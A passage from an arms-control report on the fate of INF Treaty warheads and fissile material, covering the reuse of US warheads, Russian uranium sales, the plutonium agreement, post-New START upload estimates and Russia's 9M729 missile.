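Lugar's comparison exaggerated the age of the parts. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1977, and the first Pershing IIs reached Europe only at the end of 1983, so some of these "1935 engines" were less than five years old. Old warheads can also serve on different missiles, as the W87 now does on the Minuteman III. But the W87 moved inside its own reentry vehicle, whereas the INF Treaty required the SS-20's cones to be flattened, so Soviet engineers would have needed at least a new cone and perhaps a good deal of testing. Lugar was right that reusing the warheads would take more work than bolting them onto another missile, but he was wrong to suggest that nobody would want to reuse them, since the United States later rebuilt its Pershing II warheads as aircraft bombs.

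Nitze's concession also weakens Helms's case. If the Soviets could already hit the same targets with armed long-range missiles, they gained little by transferring SS-20 warheads to those missiles. Spare warheads would help only if Moscow had or built missiles with room for more. This was a reasonable worry about the future Soviet arsenal, but much less serious than a trigger for nuclear holocaust.

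### Where the official answers conflict

On the Tuesday of the hearings, officials told the committee that the old material was unimportant because either country could produce more. In the same week, according to Time, they said the United States had insisted on keeping the warheads to guard against a shortage of fissionable material. The White House message contains both arguments within three sentences. The United States had little need of the old material if new material was easy to get. If new material was scarce, destroying warheads would have mattered, because it would have hurt the Soviet Union too.

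Both statements could be true if only the United States was short. An American warhead would then have been harder to replace than a Soviet one, and an equal exchange would have been a bad bargain for the United States. But the exchange would have been unequal, since by Time's figures the treaty covered 867 American missiles with one warhead each, against as many as 1,950 warheads on the declared Soviet SS-20s alone.

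The shortage itself is doubtful, at least for plutonium. On 23 February 1988, four weeks after Kampelman and Glitman testified, Energy Secretary John Herrington explained to Congress why his department had put a plutonium-producing reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, on standby. "We're awash in plutonium," he said. "We have more than we need." He was not referring to highly enriched uranium, which warheads also contain. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads, was in short supply because it decays and needs regular replacement, but it is not a fissile material.

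The official case makes more sense if the claim of a shortage is replaced with a weaker one, that discarding the material would have been wasteful. It was expensive to make, the government already owned it, and the other side could make more. "Conserves resources" can mean this, but the administration continued to cite a shortage. In September 1988, Vice President George Bush watched the first two Pershings burn at an army plant in East Texas. *A Breakthrough in Arms Control?* (Farenthold, 1988) reported that the warheads were at an undisclosed location and that the administration's explanation for keeping them was still a shortage of nuclear materials.

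Glitman's assurance that only the fissionable material would survive does not match the treaty. The protocol exempts the whole "nuclear warhead device", including the chemical explosive and the second stage as well as the pit, and does not require the owner to disable it. He may have been using "warhead" to mean the complete reentry vehicle, as the Russian text does, and crushing the cone would make that inoperable. But the part removed beforehand was still a complete explosive, not just the fissionable material. The State Department's note blurs the same distinction. It begins by saying that nobody has to eliminate the "nuclear warhead devices" and ends by praising the retention of "the fissionable material from the warheads". A senator who relied on either statement could have concluded that the treaty required the bombs to be dismantled.

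Officials were also inconsistent about whether the treaty concerned warheads. Shultz had told the committee on the first day that the Soviets would give up deployed missiles able to carry four times as many warheads as the American ones. The American draft treaty of March 1987 had set a limit of 100 warheads for each side. Both figures described what the missiles could carry, and Shultz's wording was accurate. But the administration measured the treaty's benefits in warheads, and when Helms asked what would happen to the warheads, it told him that the treaty was about missiles.

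Senators reviewing the INF Treaty sent the administration hundreds of questions and demanded the entire negotiating record, though it is doubtful that any of them read all of it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012). After 21 days of hearings, the committee recommended approval and dismissed the conservatives' objections. It considered the most serious objection to be that satellites could easily miss Soviet violations, but judged this "probably" unfounded (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*). Helms continued his opposition on the floor with an amendment to delay the treaty until the president certified the Soviet count of SS-20s. The Senate set the amendment aside on 23 May by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 1988) and approved the treaty later that week.

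Biden returned to the subject in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when the same committee was considering START I. The committee approved a condition he proposed: in any further treaty on strategic arms, the president should seek ways to monitor both the number of nuclear weapons in each side's stockpile and the plants that could produce fissile material for more.

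## What happened to the warheads and the material afterwards?

The United States rebuilt one of its two main INF warhead types as an aircraft bomb and left the other in storage for about two decades. Little is known about what the Soviet Union did with its warheads. Two later agreements aimed to eliminate weapons material permanently, but they specified amounts of uranium and plutonium in tonnes, so they could not show what had happened to any particular warhead.

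### The Pershing II warhead becomes a bomb

The Pershing II carried the W85 warhead, whose yield could be set from 0.3 to 80 kilotons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Unclassified Tour of the Nuclear Weapons Instructional Museum* (2012) describes the W85 as a Los Alamos design that used major components of the B61, a bomb carried by fighters and bombers. The shared components made it easy to convert the warhead into a bomb, the B61-10.

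According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, production engineering for the B61-10 started in April 1989 and quantity production in June 1990. The army did not destroy its last Pershing II until May 1991. For almost a year, then, US weapons plants were legally returning the warheads to service while the United States burned the missiles under Soviet inspection.

Sandia National Laboratories and the Defense Nuclear Agency described the plan in a secret 1990 handbook, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) later released with heavy deletions. The handbook lists the B61-10 under "new production", as one of several weapons that would let the military retire all its B43 and B57 bombs, which dated from the early 1960s. Unlike the B57, the W85 had a modern system to prevent accidental detonation and a chemical explosive that resists shock and fire. The warheads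 left over from the INF Treaty therefore helped to modernise the American bomb stockpile.

The government keeps the number of each type secret, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency says only that "numerous" W85s became bombs. The Los Alamos Study Group (2010), a New Mexico organisation critical of the weapons laboratories, tabulated estimates by two independent analysts, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. They estimated that there were 206 B61-10s in 2007, all in reserve. Outside estimates of W85 production reach about 215, so if both figures are right, nearly every W85 became a bomb.

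Some of the bombs went back to Europe, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*. A Pershing II fired from West Germany could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Soviet defences had little chance of stopping it. An aircraft carrying a bomb takes much longer and can be shot down. The treaty therefore removed the weapon that had most alarmed Moscow, even though some of the explosives from those missiles returned to Europe.

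The B61-10 long outlasted the Pershing II. A Department of Defense report for fiscal year 2010 still listed it in the "enduring stockpile", and *US nuclear forces* (Kristensen, 2016) placed it in the inactive stockpile, which holds weapons without the tritium they need for full yield. The government retired it later that year, after the W85 had spent about a quarter of a century in a bomb, compared with less than eight years on a missile.

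### The cruise missile warhead stays on the shelf

The ground-launched cruise missile carried the W84 warhead, which had a maximum yield of about 150 kilotons. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, puts production at about 400. Production ended in 1988, after Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty banning the missile. The Los Alamos Study Group's table gives a lower estimate of 383 for 2007, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W-84 Warhead* (2001) gives 350.

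The 1990 handbook records that the W84 warheads, then four years old on average, would move to the inactive reserve that year because of the treaty. Without tritium they could produce only their lowest yield, about 0.2 kilotons, but technicians could have restored the higher yields by refilling the tritium. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive in 2001, the United States was likely to keep the warheads indefinitely, and engineers could probably adapt them fairly easily to other cruise missiles or to bombs.

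The government retired the W84 in 2006 and 2007. A few years later, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle American warheads, had begun taking W84s apart. Its press release mistakenly listed the W84 as still in the inactive stockpile, which the agency said it would correct after Kristensen queried it. A foreign government had little hope of tracking the warhead through public statements when the agency responsible for it could misreport its status.

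Even dismantling a warhead did not rule out reusing its parts. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review said designers could consider putting nuclear components from one warhead into another. The agency told Kristensen that the W84, like other retired warheads, "will be assessed for reuse applications as appropriate", and that it was too early to assume its components would be scrapped.

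In October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say* (Leone, 2018) describes a discussion of which warhead a new nuclear missile might carry. Frank Miller, who had handled arms control on George W. Bush's National Security Council, suggested the W84 or the W80, the warhead of the current air-launched cruise missile. Jim Miller, a defence official under Obama, said that either would need refurbishing at a minimum. Pantex had by then been dismantling W84s for several years, and the number still intact was secret. The ground-launched missiles that the US Army began deploying abroad in 2024 carry conventional warheads, so they use neither the W84 nor the W80.

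### Was reuse "hardly practical"?

Senator Lugar's January 1988 claim proved wrong for the W85 within two and a half years. Going from production engineering to quantity production took 14 months.

The W85 was unusually easy to reuse because it shared its design with a bomb that the United States was still making. The W84 also belonged to the B61 family, but nobody put it on another weapon, most likely because the United States had no use for it. The military already had the W80 for its air- and sea-launched cruise missiles, and after 1991 it was cutting its arsenal. The two warheads had similar technical prospects, so their different fates suggest that demand mattered more than engineering.

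The two American cases disprove the general claim that old warheads have no practical second use, but they are weak evidence on whether Soviet engineers could have moved SS-20 warheads to intercontinental missiles, as Helms feared. A bomb falls slowly compared with a reentry vehicle, and a cruise missile flies like an aircraft, so a warhead in either one faces much less heat and deceleration than a warhead on a long-range ballistic missile.

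### The SS-20 warheads

There were at most about 1,950 SS-20 warheads, and the public record of them ends at the elimination site. The Soviet government never had to report how many nuclear devices it had removed, where it stored them or what it did with them next.

The Soviet Union also made no later promise that clearly covered the SS-20 warheads. In October 1991 Gorbachev responded to a similar announcement by President Bush by pledging to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles. The SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, so its warheads fell outside those categories. Russia later announced large cuts in its shorter-range nuclear weapons, but no foreign inspector checked the cuts.

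Russia has probably dismantled or rebuilt most of the SS-20 warheads because of their age. The youngest would now be almost 40 years old. Analysts generally believe that Soviet designers built warheads to last ten or fifteen years and relied on factories to remanufacture them, whereas American designers aimed for longer lives. The metal could be in newer Russian warheads or in storage, and some of the uranium may have gone to an American power station.

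### Pits in storage

When Pantex dismantles a warhead, its two most valuable parts, the pit and the secondary, survive. Workers remove the chemical explosive, store the pit at the same plant, and send the secondary to the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Kristensen estimated in January 2016 that Pantex held about 20,000 pits and Y-12 perhaps 4,500 secondaries. The American stockpile was then about 4,500 warheads, so the United States had more than four stored pits for every warhead in it. Another 2,500 warheads were retired and waiting for dismantlement. In 2010, the Los Alamos Study Group had put the surplus pits alone at about 15,000 and cited a newspaper report from nearby Amarillo that Pantex might run out of room for pits in 2014.

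The United States also dismantled many warheads without a treaty that required it. By the Pentagon's figures, the stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 4,571 in September 2015. No foreign inspector verified either total. Russia has not published a comparable figure, so outsiders have to estimate its stockpile.

American designers have since built new weapons around old nuclear parts. The B61-12, a guided bomb, uses the nuclear explosive package of the B61-4, which the W85 resembled. In 2016, Kristensen put its expected cost at about $10 billion for some 480 bombs, or roughly $21 million each, so reusing the nuclear parts did not make the weapon cheap. The government also planned an "interoperable" missile warhead that would combine the W87's nuclear package with other components from the W78.

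The United States has many pits in storage but is spending tens of billions of dollars to make more. One reason is that each pit is made for a particular design. Its size and shape have to suit the explosive around it and the secondary beside it, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so designers are reluctant to use combinations that no one has tried. Some types are also scarce. Technicians take a few warheads apart each year to check their condition and destroy about one pit of each type in the process. The W88, a submarine missile warhead, had few spare pits because Rocky Flats closed early in the warhead's production. When Los Alamos regained the ability to manufacture a small number of pits in 2007 (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2008), it made pits for the W88.

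The current programme is for the W87-1, which replaced the first interoperable warhead. In October 2024 Los Alamos completed the first new W87-1 pit to meet the stockpile standard. Critics of the programme would prefer the government to reuse existing pits. The number of pits stored at Pantex partly supports them, but the total does not show how many would suit the warheads the military wants.

### Selling weapons uranium as reactor fuel

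Uranium is easier to dispose of than plutonium because it can be diluted. Bomb uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, while most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. If a plant mixes the two kinds of uranium as a gas, no simple chemical process can separate them, because they are the same element. To recover bomb uranium, someone would have to enrich the mixture again.

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy the fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years. The programme became known as Megatons to Megawatts. Russian workers cut metal weapon components into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, purified it and converted it to uranium hexafluoride gas. They then blended the gas with uranium enriched to about 1.5 percent. Each tonne of weapons uranium made roughly 30 tonnes of reactor material:

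(90 − 1.5) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 30.5

The uranium in the final product was typically enriched to 4.4 percent. For much of the programme, it supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, which produced about a fifth of the country's electricity. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013.

American monitors could visit each of the Russian processing plants several times a year. They used portable instruments to check the enrichment of metal in closed containers, and watched workers feed shavings into the furnaces. At the blending plants, the United States also installed equipment that ran between visits and monitored the three pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the diluting gas, and the resulting mixture.

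The equipment had to measure the uranium without opening the pipes. One instrument detected the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off naturally, which indicated the enrichment. Another sent short bursts of neutrons into the gas to split a few uranium atoms. The gas carried the fragments down the pipe to a detector that picked up their radiation. The delay showed how fast the gas was moving, and the strength of the signal showed how much uranium-235 it contained. Readings from the three pipes had to agree, so it would have been hard for the Russians to pass off ordinary uranium as diluted bomb material.

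The monitors had no access to the plants where Russian workers took the warheads apart. They could confirm that weapons-grade uranium had gone into the pipes and that reactor-grade uranium had come out, but they relied on Russia's word that the metal came from dismantled warheads rather than from stockpiled material that had never been in one. The often-quoted total of 20,000 warheads eliminated comes from dividing 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium by a nominal 25 kilograms per warhead, not from counting warheads.

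Russia gave up 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, whether or not the metal had ever been in a warhead, and could not get it back from spent American fuel. But outside estimates put Russia's remaining highly enriched uranium at more than 600 tonnes, enough for many times its present arsenal.

In 1988 the State Department had argued that destroying warheads would be meaningless without a ban on making new ones. When the United States agreed to buy Russia's uranium, no treaty prohibited Russia from enriching more for weapons, although Russia had announced that it had stopped. The United States still thought the purchase worthwhile, but its reasons had changed. After the Soviet collapse, American officials worried about theft and unpaid nuclear workers at least as much as about a larger Russian arsenal. The purchase nevertheless showed that the two countries could destroy weapons material under monitoring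 while keeping warhead designs secret.

### The plutonium agreement

Plutonium cannot be diluted in the same way. Almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb, and if plutonium is mixed with uranium, a chemical plant can separate them. In September 2000 the United States and Russia completed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which required each to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. At four kilograms each, the combined 68 tonnes would have been enough for about 17,000 weapons.

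The main method was to make the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and use it in power reactors. This would consume some of the plutonium, change the isotopic mix of the rest, and leave it in spent fuel so radioactive that recovering it would require a heavily shielded plant. The two governments revised the agreement in 2010 to let Russia use its fast reactors, and the agreement took effect in July 2011. Disposal was due to start in 2018 at a minimum of 1.3 tonnes a year on each side. At that rate, 34 tonnes would take 26 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency was to verify the work.

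The American half failed first. The cost of the fuel plant at Savannah River rose so far that in 2016 the Obama administration proposed abandoning it and instead mixing the plutonium with an inert powder and burying it in a salt formation in New Mexico. Russia had not agreed to this, and President Vladimir Putin objected that the United States could dig the plutonium up, purify it and use it in weapons again. The objection was politically convenient, since relations had collapsed after Russia's annexation of Crimea, but it was technically sound because burial would make the plutonium hard to recover without changing its isotopes. Defenders of the American plan could reply that retrieving tonnes of material from a deep repository would be slow, expensive and easy to notice.

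Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. His conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a reduction of American forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. He also declared that Russia would not use its 34 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency had not verified the disposal of any plutonium under the agreement, so the United States had only that declaration to rely on. In October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement.

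The United States cancelled the fuel plant in 2018 and continued diluting the plutonium until May 2025, when Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop most of that work and offer the plutonium to companies as reactor fuel. At Savannah River, contractors are converting the unfinished fuel plant into a factory that will make new pits.

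## How fast could forces be rebuilt from what was kept?

A country needs warheads and also places to carry them, so the largest force it can field is the smaller of two numbers. If W is the number of working warheads and P is the number of places for them on missiles and bombers, then:

largest force = min(W, P)

Suppose a country has 12 missiles with room for three warheads each, and 36 warheads to fill them. It then agrees to cut its force to 12 mounted warheads. The table compares four ways of doing this, on the assumption that remounting stored warheads takes six months, building the missiles takes four years and building the warheads takes ten, and that factories can work on both at once.

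| Method | Places left | Warheads left | Time to return to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store two warheads from each missile | 36 | 36 | 6 months |
| Destroy eight missiles, keep all warheads | 12 | 36 | 4 years |
| Destroy 24 warheads, keep all missiles | 36 | 12 | 10 years |
| Destroy eight missiles and 24 warheads | 12 | 12 | 10 years |

Destroying eight missiles cuts today's force by two-thirds, but the country can get back to 36 warheads on missiles just by building new missiles. The delay depends on whichever missing part takes longest to replace. If the country destroys both missiles and warheads, its new missiles are ready after four years but have no warheads for another six, so destroying the old missiles doesn't lengthen the delay. If a country that makes warheads faster than missiles destroyed both, it would be waiting for the missiles, and the loss of the warheads wouldn't matter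 to the delay.

Real forces, including those in the cases below, are more complicated because a warhead has to fit its carrier and commanders have to trust a missile that has been stored for years.

### What the United States could field

New START had no limit on stored warheads, so both countries kept large reserves. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated how many of these each country could put back into service and how long it would take. These are her American figures:

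| | Deployed | Maximum | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| ICBMs | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | |

(Knox also gives a deployed total of 1,770, probably because it includes about 100 American bombs in Europe.)

Bomber weapons count as "deployed" when they are stored at a bomber base, since the aircraft do not normally carry them. Most of the other 480 are in an underground store in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and the Air Force would only have to truck them to the bases. New START would have allowed this because it counted each bomber as one warhead.

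Using all 780 would be harder than moving them. The ten B-2 bombers assigned to nuclear missions can carry 16 bombs each, or 160 in total, so the Air Force would need all 18 of its B-2s to carry the 280 available bombs. The other 500 weapons are cruise missiles for the B-52, and the missiles are scarcer than the warheads. In 2007 the United States decided to scrap all of a newer type of nuclear cruise missile and all but 528 of an older type. Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, say that this removed much of the fastest way to enlarge the force. They do not expect a replacement missile to be in service until 2030. No treaty required the United States to scrap those missiles, but the decision shows that destroying a carrier can cause a long delay when the factory that made it has closed.

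The submarine estimate depends on how many warheads the Navy is willing to put on each missile. The fleet has 14 submarines with 20 working launch tubes each, and a missile can carry eight warheads, so the fleet has room for 2,240 warheads, more than the 1,920 Knox estimates. But in 2022 only 220 of the 280 tubes held missiles. Those missiles could carry 1,760 warheads, so the Navy would have to put missiles in at least 20 more tubes to reach 1,920.

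The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the Navy could in theory add 800 to 900 warheads to its submarines, but that 400 to 500 is more realistic, because if every missile carried eight warheads, a president who wanted a small strike would have no suitable missile. Payne and Schneider, who favour uploading, also estimate less than the maximum. They put 1,626 warheads on submarines, because a heavier load shortens a missile's range and so limits where the submarine can hide. Combining the federation's realistic estimate for submarines with Knox's numbers for the rest gives an American total of about 3,000 rather than 3,500.

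Land-based missiles take longest because crews have to bring the warheads to each silo, whereas a submarine brings 20 missiles to one pier. About half of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs can carry three warheads and the rest carry one, for a total of 800 warheads. Payne and Schneider think 1,000 is possible in three to four years. The same crews and equipment are also needed for the Minuteman's replacement, which is already late.

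Uploading is cheap because the warheads already exist. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that going up to 3,500 warheads would cost the Defense Department about $100 million in one-time expenses, according to Payne and Schneider. If the United States had instead destroyed the 1,830 reserve warheads in Knox's estimate, along with their pits, and had to make a new pit for each, this would take about 23 years at the planned rate of 80 a year. Using suitable pits from storage would shorten that, but the comparison gives some idea of how much more time destroying the warheads could have gained.

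### What Russia could field

Knox, drawing on estimates by the Federation of American Scientists, puts Russia's deployed force at 1,718 warheads and its maximum at 2,832. Its ICBMs could go from 878 warheads to 1,254, its submarines from 640 to 992 and its bombers from 200 to 586. She expects a timetable similar to the American one, with bombers taking weeks, submarines months and ICBMs years.

Estimates for Russia are less certain because it publishes little about its stockpile. Some analysts believe it could upload thousands more warheads. Russia also has working warhead factories, which an American intelligence chief said in 2019 could process thousands of warheads a year. If that is still true, missiles are more likely than warheads to limit the growth of Russia's forces. The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* (2025) points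 out that Russia is near the end of a long modernisation programme and could build more missiles by keeping its production lines open for a few more years.

New START's negotiators limited launchers in storage as well as deployed ones, to make it harder for either side to bring its reserve warheads into service suddenly. The earlier Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no limit on delivery vehicles. According to Payne and Schneider, this was intentional, so that the United States could rearm quickly if needed.

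### Since the limits ended

In September 2025 Russian president Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Two days before that, Rose Gottemoeller, New START's chief American negotiator, told Congress she feared that Russia would upload warheads rapidly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire*. After the treaty ended, Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The United States said in an official statement, quoted in *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, that it could use its stored weapons to expand its forces "if directed by the President".

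Neither country appears to have started a large upload. The evidence is thin, because nobody has inspected a missile under New START since March 2020 and satellites cannot see under a nose cone. Even without inspections, though, the State Department judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

The United States has made some preparations for rebuilding. Congress has paid for work to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had disabled, and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on the Minuteman III. In August 2026, two senior officials previewing a review of nuclear strategy at a conference in Omaha talked about short-range weapons but did not say whether the long-range force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

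On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no time frame for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the declaration contained no reductions either. Trump wants a treaty that includes China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has little reason to agree because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

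### Should the United States upload?

The American argument for uploading is mainly about China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. Payne and Schneider argue that a force kept within New START's limits probably cannot cover the new Chinese targets as well as the Russian ones. They say new submarines and missiles will arrive too late to help, so stored warheads are the only quick remedy. They also think a larger force would reassure Asian allies who might otherwise build their own nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, similarly called the old limits "no longer relevant in 2026", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, written for the American Enterprise Institute in late October, Balzer (2026) said the administration "would be right to upload warheads".

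The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals* argues that more Chinese missiles require more American warheads only if the United States plans to destroy those missiles before China can launch them, a mission called damage limitation. The association doubts that this mission is still feasible, citing a 2020 model of a nuclear war in 2025. In that model, after an American first strike, China had a better than 90 percent chance of landing at least one warhead on the United States if its forces were on full alert, and a 40 percent chance on a normal day. The model used estimates from before the discovery of China's new missile fields, so the real chances are probably higher.

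Supporters of uploading reply that it need not start an arms race with Russia, because more warheads on the same number of American missiles would give Russia no new targets to cover and so no need for a larger force. This is reasonable as far as targeting goes, but it assumes that Russian leaders care only about targeting. The association expects them to match an American increase for status as well, and Russia has the production lines to do it. The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $100 million excludes the cost of responding to Russia's reaction.

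Knox has a separate objection to putting more warheads in silos. A silo cannot move, so Russia could hope to destroy three American warheads by hitting one silo. In a crisis, this would give Russia more reason to strike first and the United States more reason to launch on warning of an attack. Submarines at sea do not have this problem, so the case for uploading them is stronger than the case for uploading ICBMs. Submarines are also quicker to load.

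The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may give less weight to damage limitation in the August review, which would remove one of the main justifications for a larger long-range force. Some Republicans in Congress oppose the change.

Both sides of this debate accept that the stored warheads could return to service, mostly within months, but they disagree about whether returning them would be wise.

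### Would a hidden INF missile still work?

Under START I and New START, each side kept many missiles onto which it could reload warheads. The INF Treaty left no legal missiles of the banned types, so a side that wanted to use the old warheads in the same way had to hide some missiles or build new ones.

Senator Helms and others feared that the Soviet Union was hiding SS-20 missiles. Edward Rowny, a retired general who advised Reagan on arms control, answered in 1988 that the ban on flight tests would erode the Soviets' confidence in any missiles they had hidden. Solid rocket fuel can crack or come away from its casing as it ages, and guidance instruments drift. A government that cannot fire a few missiles each year gradually becomes less sure how many of the others would work.

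The United States normally fires several unarmed Minuteman III missiles a year to confirm that they still work and to measure their accuracy. It fired one from California on 17 November 2026, two days before the Shenzhen summit, according to *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026). The Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier.

Losing confidence in missiles' reliability has much the same effect as losing some of the missiles. Suppose a planner wants a 90 percent chance that at least one missile reaches a target. If each missile works 70 percent of the time, two are enough, since both would fail only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If reliability falls to 45 percent, the planner needs four, so the same hidden force covers half as many targets. Without recent tests, the planner may not know which reliability figure is right.

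Rowny's argument was sound for a force meant to destroy airfields and command posts in a surprise attack, which had been NATO's main worry about the SS-20. But the test ban offered little protection at first, because reliability declines over years, and a government that wanted only to threaten cities could do so with a few unreliable missiles.

### Missiles that the treaty allowed

The Soviet Union also had less need to hide SS-20s because it could aim other missiles at the same targets. The most obvious was the SS-25, a truck-mobile ICBM first deployed in 1985, which had about twice the range of an SS-20. Both missiles came from the same factory at Votkinsk, and their first stages looked similar from the outside, which was the main reason American inspectors monitored the factory's gates. The Soviet Union could go on building and flight-testing the SS-25, so its engineers and crews stayed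 in practice.

The SS-25 was an expensive substitute for the SS-20, as Nitze had told the Senate long-range missiles generally were. It carried one warhead, while the SS-20 carried three. In 1987 the Soviet Union had 405 deployed SS-20s, which could carry 1,215 warheads. By September 1990 it had 288 SS-25s, which could carry 288, and any aimed at Europe were unavailable for targets in the United States. START I then limited the SS-25, which made the trade-off stricter. The SS-25 therefore replaced only part of the SS-20 force, and the substitution began before the INF Treaty took effect.

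Cruise missiles were easier to replace because the INF Treaty banned only those launched from land. The ground-launched cruise missile that the United States destroyed in 1991 was a version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy kept buying for its ships and submarines. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, it launched a Tomahawk from a ground launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres.

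After the test, the army still had to develop a truck-drawn launcher, train units and find a country willing to host them. It received its first battery of the launcher, called Typhon, in late 2022 and sent one to the Philippines in April 2024, four years and eight months after the treaty ended. Typhon's missiles carry conventional warheads. A nuclear version is further off, although in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill recommended authorising new ground-launched nuclear weapons. The United States may also be short of suitable warheads for a nuclear version, because it had been taking the old W84s apart.

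### Russia's 9M729

Russia developed the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile, while the INF Treaty was still in force, according to the United States. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the tests, which American officials say began in 2008. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

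According to the United States, Russia had units with the 9M729 missile in service by early 2017. Russia denied for years that the missile existed and acknowledged it only after Washington named it in late 2017. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, which the display could not confirm. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which would make the Russian figure false if they identified the missile correctly.

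Russia has also returned to ballistic missiles in the range that the INF Treaty banned. In November 2024 it fired one called Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the missile's design came from the RS-26, which Russia had tested as an ICBM. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise not to deploy such missiles first, and at the end of that year it announced that Oreshnik was on duty in Belarus. Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but there is no public evidence that any are with the missiles there.

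### How much time did the destruction gain?

Destroying carriers did not delay the return of warheads that had been taken off missiles still in service, because those missiles were still available to carry them. The delay comes from reloading, which takes about six months for American submarines and three years or more for ICBMs.

START I delayed any rebuilding for much longer where it removed whole missiles and their silos. It halved the Soviet force of ten-warhead heavy ICBMs. A factory in Ukraine had built them, so Russia lost the production line when the Soviet Union broke up. Its own replacement, the Sarmat, did not make a full test flight until April 2022. Russia could probably have moved faster with more money and a stronger motive, but even an urgent programme for a new heavy missile would have taken many years, and the warheads Russia had kept could not shorten that time.

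If the American account of the 9M729 is right, the INF Treaty kept both countries from deploying ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges for about 25 years after the last ones were destroyed. Both could have built them much sooner. The 9M729 took roughly eight years to go from its first test to its first units, partly because Russia was hiding the work. The American launcher took less than five years to reach a foreign base. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union could probably have resumed production in a year or two, because Votkinsk was still working and the SS-20's designers were still employed. It also already had up to 1,950 warheads for the missiles.

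## What is the difference between disabling a bomber or launch tube and destroying it?

Under New START, a government could stop a bomber counting toward the limits by cutting it up or by converting it, which meant altering it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons and then flying it as an ordinary bomber. Governments had the same choice for submarine launch tubes. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 launch tubes, and Russia complained that it could not confirm the result.

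### What counted as a conversion

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explains that conversion had to make a launcher or bomber "incapable of employing" long-range missiles or nuclear arms. The owner had to do the work in a way that let the other side confirm the result, and could then use the converted item for anything the treaty did not forbid.

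The owner had a lot of freedom in choosing the method. The protocol listed two procedures for bombers, one of which altered the external attachments for the pylons that hold weapons under the wings. The owner could also devise its own procedure. If the other side had doubts about a new procedure, it could raise them in the treaty's standing commission and ask for a demonstration, but the owner could keep working in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) calls the rules for conversion and elimination "far less demanding" than those of START I.

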